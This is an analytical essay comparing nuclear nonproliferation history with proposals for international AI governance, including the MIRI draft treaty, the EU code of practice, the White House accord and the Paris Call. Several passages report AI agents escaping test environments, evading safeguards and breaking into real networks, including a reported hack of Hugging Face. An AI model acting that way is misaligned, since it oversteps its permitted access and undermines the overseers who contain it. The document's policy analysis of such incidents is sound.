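In 1957, governments that wanted strong inspections got much less than they had hoped for. But the new International Atomic Energy Agency had staff, procedures and nearly all the important countries as members, and it was ready when the NPT needed inspectors in 1970. This is a reasonable argument for founding a weak AI body. It also shows the risk for a government that would accept the body only because it is weak, since the body could later be strengthened.

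### Why India refused the NPT

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and took effect two years later. It divides its members by whether they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that had (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. All other members give up nuclear weapons permanently and open all their nuclear material to IAEA inspection. In return, the treaty promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology.

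India abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1968, and it has never signed. China had beaten India in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb in 1964. Under the treaty's cut-off date, India's most dangerous neighbour could therefore keep its nuclear weapons, but India could not acquire any. Indian diplomats had asked for matching obligations on nuclear and non-nuclear states, and the treaty's vague promise of disarmament did not satisfy them. Joining would have put India at a large and permanent disadvantage, unlike joining the IAEA in 1957.

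Staying out began to harm India's nuclear programme only after India tested a device in 1974, using plutonium from the Canadian reactor. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, and the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Because of a 1978 American law, the United States stopped supplying fuel for an Indian power station it had helped to build. In 1992 the suppliers made new exports generally conditional on inspection of all the buyer's nuclear facilities. India had planned 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000 but had fewer than 3,000. Engineering problems and a lack of money explain some of this gap, but by 2008 Indian plants were running at about half their capacity because they lacked uranium.

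That September the suppliers exempted India from their rule. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection by 2014 and repeated a voluntary pledge not to test. It kept its weapons and did not open the other eight reactors to inspectors. The Bush administration had pushed for the waiver because it wanted India as a partner as China's power grew, and American companies hoped to sell reactors. Pakistan wanted similar treatment but did not get it.

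So India eventually got much of what the treaty offers without accepting its central term, but only 34 years after its first test. Few other countries have a market or strategic position that would make suppliers rewrite their rules for them. India may well consider the delay worth it, since it kept weapons it regards as essential. A country with no frontier programme to protect would face the same kind of exclusion if it refused to join an AI agency, but would gain much less by refusing.

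### How Brazil came to join

Brazil also called the NPT discriminatory and stayed out for thirty years. Its neighbour and rival, Argentina, stayed out too, so each had a reason to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. After both returned to civilian government in the 1980s, they began to open their nuclear sites to each other. In 1991 they created a joint agency to inspect each other's facilities and agreed that the IAEA could inspect them as well.

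Brazil joined the NPT in 1998, three years after Argentina. By then it had already accepted most of the treaty's practical obligations, under arrangements it had helped to design. Brazil's Congress recorded its understanding that the nuclear powers would take effective steps to eliminate their weapons. They have not done so, but Brazil kept its uranium enrichment and its project to build a nuclear-powered submarine. The Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted Brazil in 1996, while India applied in 2016 and has been kept out by China's opposition.

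The treaty was as unequal in 1998 as in 1968, but Brazil was more secure because it no longer feared an Argentine bomb. India still feared Chinese and Pakistani bombs. A government that distrusts an AI inspectorate could follow Brazil by agreeing to reciprocal inspections of large data centres with the one or two countries it worries about most. If these inspections worked, the government could later join a wider body with few new concessions.

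### What members gave up in 1995

Some governments did not want to bind themselves to the NPT permanently, so negotiators agreed that after 25 years the members would decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. When the members met in New York in April 1995, the countries without nuclear weapons had unusual leverage because all five nuclear powers wanted the treaty extended indefinitely.

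Indonesia and several other non-aligned countries proposed renewing the treaty for successive 25-year periods, which would have preserved that leverage. But Canada gathered more than a hundred sponsors for an indefinite extension, already a majority of the members. On 11 May the conference made the treaty permanent without a vote. In exchange, the countries without nuclear weapons got more thorough review meetings, a set of disarmament principles that included completing a nuclear test ban by 1996, and a resolution in favour of a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

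Little of what states promised when they extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 was enforceable. Governments completed the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. The Middle East still has no nuclear-weapon-free zone, and the review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without agreement on a final document. After 1995 a dissatisfied member could still threaten to leave, but leaving would have frightened its neighbours, and it would have lost access to technology. In 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

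Making the treaty permanent did have a real benefit, because most members wanted it chiefly to keep their neighbours from building bombs, and permanence made that promise more dependable. They could perhaps have kept this assurance and some pressure on the nuclear powers by making each renewal automatic once a specific step, such as the test ban's entry into force, had happened. But if the nuclear powers had then failed to act, the other members would have had to back down or lose a treaty that protected them. Members of an AI agency with an expiry date would face the same problem. The date gives them leverage only if they could tolerate letting the agreement lapse, and they should get what they were promised before they give the date up.

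### A draft treaty run by two countries

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote out most of the rules that such an agency might enforce. The institute, an American group, considers superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) a threat to human survival. The draft agreement would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

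The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes (FLOP). It forbids any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need permission. Members have 120 days to move every large group of AI chips into declared facilities, where inspectors can monitor them. A group is large if it is more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen such chips could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to perform 10²⁴.

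In the draft by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council decides policy by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work under a director whom the Council appoints, and either Council member can veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues say the Council emulates the IAEA's Board of Governors. The resemblance is slight, since the IAEA began with 23 governors and the whole membership elected ten of them. The draft allows the Council to grow but sets no criteria for admitting new members.

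A country without frontier developers would have much to contest. At Bridgetown, Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, a member of the UN's scientific panel, said that AI models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. If his university wanted to correct this by training a model with 5×10²² FLOP, under the draft it would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, and either could refuse. The technical body can exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology, but either Council member can veto an exemption.

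Inspections are also unequal, because a surprise inspection needs the Council's consensus. The United States and China could each block one on its own territory, which no other member could do. The technical body must pass everything it learns to those two governments. The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI cheaper or more capable. Any transfer of chip-making equipment needs the Council's consensus, so a country that hoped to build its own AI industry would need permission from the United States and China, its competitors.

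In return, members may continue to use, buy and make AI chips under supervision. Chip sales to members carry a presumption of approval, and sales to outsiders a presumption of denial. Outsiders could also face sanctions and, if they pursued superintelligence, action to disrupt their projects. The Council's members pay the regular budget, so other countries would owe no dues. If Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, the greatest benefit is survival, but outsiders would share it, so access to chips is what would persuade a reluctant government to sign.

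### Belfield's four institutions

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) also relies on chips, but divides the work among four institutions that governments could build in stages.

| Institution | What it would do | Position of a state without frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| National regulation | Check the largest training runs, from a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP that would rise over time | Few or no companies to regulate |
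| International AI Agency | Harmonise and monitor national systems; promote research and share benefits | Gains expertise and reassurance about other countries |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Allow imports of advanced chips only by states whose regulation the agency has certified | Keeps access to chips if it passes |
| Allied partnership | Train frontier models in a joint project led by the United States | Outside unless it is an ally |

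Belfield's threshold is ten thousand times higher than the level at which Scher and colleagues would require permission, so the university in Pretoria could train its model freely. Its government would still need a certified regulatory system to import the newest chips. That requirement would be hardest to meet for countries with few trained officials, even though it looks neutral. A poorer state would have good reason to ask for help with certification, and for continued access to chips until that help arrives.

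It might also object to who sets the standard. Belfield expects the agency to grow out of the network of AI safety institutes, whose members are mostly rich American allies, and the fourth institution is openly an alliance. China complained about such arrangements well before he wrote. In CNN's *UN Secretary General embraces calls for a new UN agency on AI* (2023), China's ambassador accuses developed countries of building "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing other countries' technology.

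Belfield keeps the agency and the chip agreement separate, so a government could join one and refuse the other, as India joined the IAEA but refused the NPT. Scher and colleagues put everything into a single text, though they expect real governments to spread it over several agreements. Governments that object to some terms would normally prefer separate agreements, while sponsors would prefer a package because a country that wants chips will accept more terms to get them.

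Some countries without frontier developers could ask for much more than the rest. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide of each export-controlled nuclear good, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Scher and colleagues note that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Belgium and Portugal got places on the IAEA's Board for their uranium, and either would have been easier to replace than the Netherlands is now. A reserved seat for such suppliers would give the Dutch a say in an embargo that would not work without them.

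### Where the nuclear analogy fails

The IAEA monitors physical items that it can count, and Scher and colleagues quote its figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals on containers and equipment. An AI model, by contrast, is a file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it and leave the original intact. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the draft treaty's upper limit and had made many of them available for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues concede that no treaty could stop people from using the published models.

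India needed new uranium every year, but an excluded country could keep using last year's AI models indefinitely. It would feel the loss more slowly, as its chips wore out or became outdated. This weakens the case for joining early for a government that wants AI mainly for its schools and hospitals. But a government that mainly fears misuse has reason to hurry, because an agency cannot recall what developers published before it was founded.

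Another difficulty is that limits on computing power go out of date while governments negotiate. The earlier example of a reporting limit assumed that the computing needed to train an equally capable model falls by two thirds a year, and Scher and colleagues cite research that supports this rate. If AI negotiators took as long as the IAEA's founders, about three years and eight months, and the trend held, less than a third of one chip could train what an exempt group of 16 can train today. Inspectors would then have to visit ordinary offices, or the agency would have to give up watching small users. This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips.

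Even a limit that kept up with the trend could fail to prevent some dangers, because a cap on further training does not control what existing models do. The Call cites AI systems that evaded safeguards and broke into real networks. In the best-known case, according to The Straits Times, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment in July and hacked the software repository Hugging Face. Scher and colleagues accept that more capable models would require intrusive monitoring of everyday use.

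A country that joins early therefore accepts duties that will probably expand, perhaps from a few data centres to much of its economy. Waiting does not avoid these wider duties, since a later agreement would need wider inspections from the start. The sensible condition for joining early is a vote on changes to the thresholds. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a small state could be the third country to join and still have no vote.

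The concentration of computing power matters most. Nuclear technology was also concentrated in 1957, but both superpowers joined the IAEA at the start. By the UN panel's count, the United States and China have about 90% of the capacity in the largest AI supercomputers, so an agency without them could inspect at most about a tenth of it. Its early members would have considerable influence over the rules, but those rules would not apply to the most dangerous systems. If either country decided to join later, it could demand changes first, as the United States did with the Global Partnership on AI.

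Other countries do have some leverage, however. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. A deal between them would therefore soon need other governments' cooperation, and those with skilled researchers, spare electricity or chip factories could ask for something in return.

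The IAEA's statute could take effect only after 18 ratifications, including at least three from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. An AI treaty could adapt this rule by letting work on standards and incident reports begin with any 18 members, but delaying inspections until both the United States and China had ratified. A smaller country could then join early without opening its data centres to inspection while American and Chinese ones stayed closed. Either power could block inspections indefinitely by refusing to ratify, but inspections that covered neither of them would achieve little.

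Getting into the drafting group may matter more than ratifying early. In 1956 twelve countries, including India, largely settled the formula for the IAEA's Board before the other 69 reached New York. If the United States and China ever agree on limits for frontier AI, they may well present other countries with a finished text. The governments behind the Call have a better chance of influencing that text if they agree on their own terms for seats, inspections and access to chips before then.

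## How AI firms decide whether to sign

An inspectorate for frontier AI would do most of its work inside companies, which already face a choice similar to the governments' because several organizations have asked them to sign codes and pledges. A treaty normally binds only the states that accept it, but a company has to obey the law in every market where it sells. When the European Commission invited developers to sign a code of practice in 2025, Meta could refuse, but it still had to comply with the underlying AI Act in some other way or keep its models out of the EU.

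Companies also compete with other signatories. If a safety test delays a release by a month, the developer that runs it may lose customers to a rival that skips it. The delay matters much less if every developer must accept it. A company can therefore sincerely support a strict law and still decline to make the same promise voluntarily. Sponsors can offset some of this disadvantage by offering lighter scrutiny, and signing may reassure customers.

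### What the EU code gives and requires

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the EU's code for general-purpose AI, which began in July 2024. The European Commission counts more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, campaign groups and governments, along with 1,600 written submissions. Companies could comment on the drafts without committing to sign, so even those that refused to sign could have had a say in the final text.

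The code, published on 10 July 2025, has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all developers of general-purpose models and cover documenting each model and having a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models that pose "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

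The safety chapter is the most demanding. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a developer must send the regulator a report on a model's risks before releasing it, update the report as the risks change, and assign responsibility for safety within the company. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* adds that developers must name the kinds of attacker their security is meant to stop and report serious incidents to the authorities.

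Firms that sign must also let qualified outsiders evaluate their models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: models already shown to be as safe as a comparable one, and developers that cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second could become a loophole, since a company that offers poor access or a tiny fee may attract no suitable applicants.

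In return, signatories get a simpler way to show that they obey the Act. The table draws on the European Commission's *General FAQ* and its other guidance.

| | Company that signs | Company that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Showing compliance | Follows the code | Uses other means and explains them, for instance by comparing its measures with the code's |
| Regulator's attention | Mainly checks that the company follows the code | May request information and access to models more often |
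| First year, to August 2026 | Treated as acting in good faith if it had not yet implemented everything | No such promise |
| Changes to the code | Can comment on updates before deciding whether to sign them | No such invitation |
| Leaving | At any time | Not applicable |

Signatories also sit on a taskforce chaired by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 the taskforce discussed how information about models in everyday use could help assess their risks. A company that expects other countries to base their rules on the code might value this seat more than the lighter paperwork.

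The maximum fine is the same for everyone, at 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were generally expected to face smaller fines and less scrutiny.

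These advantages are worth relatively more to small companies. Meta's sales topped $200 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be at least $6 billion. If refusing the code raised the yearly chance of that fine by one percentage point (an invented figure), the average cost would be about $60 million a year, or 0.03% of sales. For a start-up with sales of €100 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, so the same extra risk would cost 0.15% of sales, five times Meta's share. This difference helps explain why a large company with many lawyers might prefer to defend its own reading of the law.

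### Google, xAI and Meta

Most leading Western developers signed all three chapters of the EU's AI code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral AI.

Google signed while criticising the rules. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports the company's warning that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, was worried about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that might expose trade secrets. Microsoft's criticism was milder. Silicon Canals quotes a Microsoft vice president who hoped that signing would build trust in the company's models but thought the Act "would benefit from simplification". The objections did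 not change either company's duties, but they put both companies' positions on record for the next revision, with very little downside.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the code. It accepted that part of the code promotes safety, but called other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". xAI therefore gets the code's advantages only on safety. It must still meet all the Act's transparency and copyright requirements, and has to prove its compliance with them some other way.

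Meta refused the whole code. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes the company's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, as saying that Europe is "heading down the wrong path on AI". He argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Commission answers that the code creates no new obligations and only guides companies on existing ones. Both can be partly right. For example, the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them but, unlike the code, does not specify outside evaluators. A company that signs therefore has less room to argue that a less demanding method would satisfy the law.

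Meta's complaint about uncertainty is harder to accept, because a company that refuses the code has less idea of what the regulator will consider sufficient. Meta may instead have refused because it expected political support. Bertuzzi reports that the American government criticised the Commission over the code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies a year later, when it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. A company whose home government reacts this way can refuse the code more safely than a European start-up can.

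### What enforcement has shown since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine these developers on 2 August 2026. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it can give only limited extra attention to any developer.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected companies either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters another way. So the regulator judges even companies that reject the code against it, and refusing to sign gives them less freedom than it appears to.

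Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some developers of the most advanced models had to describe how they protect models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, would not name them. She said the Commission had left out some companies because it had been in close dialogue with them for months. That could be the lighter treatment promised to signatories, but she did not say that those companies had signed.

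The Commission sent separate questions about copyright to more than thirty companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries. It therefore selected them by their conduct, which the Act allows it to punish. A company that had signed nothing would not have been chosen if it had published a good summary and answered any enquiries.

The most serious cases so far involve full signatories. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July, and Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. It followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported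 that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both, possibly that month. Officially, the Commission was still studying their answers, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Meta has also disclosed a testing incident in which a model reached beyond its test environment, but no public report names Meta as the target of a planned AI Act probe. Its new trouble with the EU concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* reports that on 3 December the Commission provisionally found Meta had done too little about them. That case falls under the Digital Services Act and began in 2024, before Meta refused to sign the code, so it is not evidence of retaliation.

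After four months of enforcement, there is no public sign that refusing to sign has hurt Meta under the AI Act. Refusing also didn't stop Meta from competing, since it released a model in October that it says matches ChatGPT and Claude (Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). But the Commission doesn't publish its requests, and Meta may have received several. The incidents also differed, so we can't conclude that signing attracts investigations. It is safer to conclude that signing doesn't protect a company whose agents break into other people's systems.

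### The White House accord and the Paris Call

In autumn 2026 leading developers received invitations to sign two more documents. On 29 September the heads of six companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for AI). On 9 November President Macron presented the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The table compares how eight companies responded to both documents and to the EU code.

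| Company | EU code | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All chapters | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | All chapters | Signed | Signed |
| Google | All chapters | Signed | No |
| Microsoft | All chapters | No | Signed |
| Mistral AI | All chapters | No | Signed |
| xAI | Safety chapter | Signed | No |
| Meta | No | Signed | No |
| Nvidia | No | Signed | No |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control: internal controls on what models can do, a company team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The controls should also stop models from hacking systems in unintended ways, which at least three of the signatories' models had just done. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards,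 and accepted that governments might later turn the four layers into law.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who picks the auditors or what standards they apply. A company could hire a friendly auditor, give it a narrow task and keep the results private without violating the accord. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called Trump unserious about AI's risks. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

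In a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, reasoned that controls and audits at every major American laboratory should give people more confidence in the technology. Meta signed the accord after refusing a European code that also provides for outside evaluation, so it evidently does not object to outside evaluators as such. Unlike the code, the accord leaves open who chooses the evaluators, gives no regulator the power to judge their work, and does not cover copyright. Refusing it would also have meant turning down a president whose support Meta wants.

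The Paris Call goes further on sharing information. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories will build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, covering loss of control and misuse in cyberattacks and weapons. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, in one public collection. Developers promise to admit qualified independent experts, have a way to shut models down, and disclose known risks. Governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale harm.

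The six states that signed are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) also lists ten companies, among them Hugging Face, and four civil society groups, including SaferAI and LawZero. Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone and the American Treasury secretary took part in the meeting but are not on the list of signatories. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the British prime minister wants to pursue the subject through the G20 in 2027, and that Japan's prime minister stressed that states may monitor models in different ways. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia do not appear to have explained their absence.

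Like the accord, the Call has no sanctions and no timetable, and The Next Web reported a safety group's complaint that it cannot be enforced. But if developers publish comparable results in one place, journalists and rival companies can see who has left results out. The accord doesn't allow this, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company has followed it.

Anthropic and OpenAI signed all three texts, and each additional signature probably cost them little. A company that already pays outside evaluators to satisfy the EU code can promise outside evaluation again in Washington and Paris without hiring anyone new. A long list of pledges is therefore weak evidence of how careful a company is. A promise that requires the company to change something, such as publishing results it used to keep private, would be better evidence.

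### Giving a signature more force

Macron suggested to the Bridgetown summit in November that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to get access to markets. This would change the decision for those that stayed away. Google and Meta lose almost nothing by ignoring a declaration, but they could lose a great deal if they had to leave France, Canada and the Netherlands. In effect, a group of governments would be using go-it-alone power against companies.

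France and the Netherlands cannot close the EU's single market to a product by themselves, so the proposed rule would have to come from the EU, and the European Commission has not signed the Call. The US government would also probably treat the rule as an attack on American companies. The condition itself is weak too, because a company could sign to keep its customers and then evaluate its models exactly as before. Market access would be a better incentive if it depended on something a regulator could check, such as filing an evaluation by an approved outsider before release. The AI Act already lets the Commission restrict a model that breaks its rules.

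Companies can also propose a body themselves. OpenAI called for a global AI body in May 2026, as its founders had done three years earlier. The body proposed in 2023 would have had authority to inspect the most advanced systems, require audits, test compliance and restrict deployment, while leaving less capable models alone. A leading developer could have good commercial reasons to want this, because mandatory inspection would bind rivals that refuse voluntary codes, including foreign ones, and would remove the disadvantage of being the only careful company. It could also protect leading developers from newcomers that couldn't afford the inspections.

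Neither motive shows the proposal is insincere, and OpenAI may also believe the danger requires it. But a proposal doesn't commit a company to anything until governments write a charter. A government could test how serious OpenAI is by asking it to accept some of the same inspections now, by contract, with a published list of what inspectors may see.

### The antitrust risk of joint promises

Competition law may prevent companies from agreeing to slow down together, though states can do so without breaking it. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Two developers can legally each decide alone to delay a model, even if each hopes the other will follow. But if they promise each other to delay, a court might treat the promise like an agreement between factories to produce less.

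On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The suit faces a serious obstacle because, since 2007, the Supreme Court has required such complaints to contain facts that suggest a real agreement, and similar public statements may show only similar opinions. The court hearing the case appears not to have ruled by early December.

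A safety motive would not necessarily protect an actual agreement between firms from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. Firms can also use joint safety work to hide another purpose. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on exhaust controls to delay those controls, and the companies settled without admitting the accusation.

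Eleven days after the subscribers sued, all four defendants signed the White House accord and promised to meet regularly to set standards. The president also signed, which makes a federal prosecution less likely but does not legally exempt the firms. In 1940, the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval of an agreement among oil companies to support prices did not give the companies immunity. Private plaintiffs could still sue if they thought the firms were using the meetings to discuss release dates.

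The companies disagree about how much antitrust law should limit their cooperation on safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts whose answers the US Chamber of Commerce published that November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

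How companies make a commitment affects their antitrust risk. Under the EU code, each company sends its own form to a regulator and promises to evaluate its own models, which looks much less like a bargain between competitors than a mutual promise does. Agreements on how to test models or report incidents are also safer than agreements on when to release models or how much to train them. A developer that wants a real slowdown would do better to ask governments to require it, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

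### Two campaign groups that left

A company that joins a voluntary body often wants campaigners to join too, because their names make its promises more believable. Two campaign groups have left such bodies before, which gives some idea of what happens when campaigners withdraw.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, helped found the Global Network Initiative in 2008. Its company members, which included Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, promised to resist government demands that violated users' privacy or free expression, and to let independent assessors check how they did so. In June 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the scale of American surveillance through such companies. The EFF left that October. It did not accuse the companies of bad faith, but said that the law stopped them from speaking openly to fellow members about secret orders, and that no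 audit, however independent, would uncover what they were legally required to hide.

The Global Network Initiative largely conceded the EFF's factual point in January 2014, when it published its first assessments of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. It found all three compliant but acknowledged that American secrecy rules had kept assessors from seeing how the companies handled national security demands. That month the Justice Department let companies publish rough numbers of such demands. The companies had won this by going to court, and the initiative had also lobbied for it, so there is little reason to credit the EFF's exit. Several large telephone companies joined the initiative in 2017.

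Access Now, another digital rights group, left the Partnership on AI in October 2020. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft had founded the partnership four years earlier to develop good practice with universities and campaigners. Access Now had hoped to influence the companies through it, but concluded that the partnership had not changed their attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also found that campaigners' role in the partnership was shrinking.

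Some of the same companies had changed course that summer because of public anger over the police killing of George Floyd. Within weeks, IBM stopped selling general facial recognition software and Amazon suspended police use of its own. Access Now had not seen the partnership achieve a comparable change in years. The partnership kept its voluntary model after Access Now left. It has since published guidance on AI-generated media and on releasing powerful models, which OpenAI and others have supported, but it cannot make members follow the guidance.

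Neither departure brought down the body or visibly changed its rules. The EFF's was more useful to outsiders because it identified something specific that the assessors could not see, so readers could discount the 2014 results accordingly. Under the White House accord, an evaluator or campaigner that discovers it cannot see the most important models should announce exactly what was withheld, whether or not it leaves. Members can more easily ignore a general complaint about corporate attitudes.

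### What a partial signature achieves

xAI's choice shows how a company can accept the rules it finds reasonable without endorsing the rest. It received the code's benefits on safety and made a precise objection that the drafters can consider. The regulator also gained something, since a company that disliked two thirds of the code still accepted the chapter on the gravest risks. An all-or-nothing code might have lost xAI entirely, as it lost Meta.

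Splitting the code this way did little harm because the AI Act still applies to the subjects of the chapters xAI left out. No law backs a voluntary pledge like the Paris Call, so a company that signed only half of it would not be held to the other half. Sponsors of a purely voluntary body should therefore be more cautious about letting companies sign only some of its terms. Perhaps they should not let companies opt out of outside evaluation, because without it nobody can check whether companies keep their other promises.

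It is much less clear whether companies that signed the code have strengthened or weakened the rules. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, argued in 2025 that the large developers had privileged access to the code's drafters and used it to weaken the text. But that happened before anyone signed, so it shows the influence companies had through drafting, not through membership. The code has not changed since then, and neither Google's criticism nor xAI's refusal to sign part of it has won a public concession.

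There is also little evidence of strengthening. The accord's provision for outside auditors resembles a requirement in the EU code. Three of the accord's six signatories had already accepted that code in full, and xAI had accepted its safety chapter. This may have made outside audits easier for them to promise in Washington, though no public evidence shows that they asked for the provision. An open letter described by Uuk warns that the EU code's most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check them.

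The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, so a review is due by about July 2027. If it publishes the taskforce's comments alongside the revised text, anyone can see whether the signatories asked for tougher evaluations or wider exceptions, and which requests succeeded. Without that record, a company can tell campaigners that it is improving the rules from inside while telling its investors that it is keeping them manageable.
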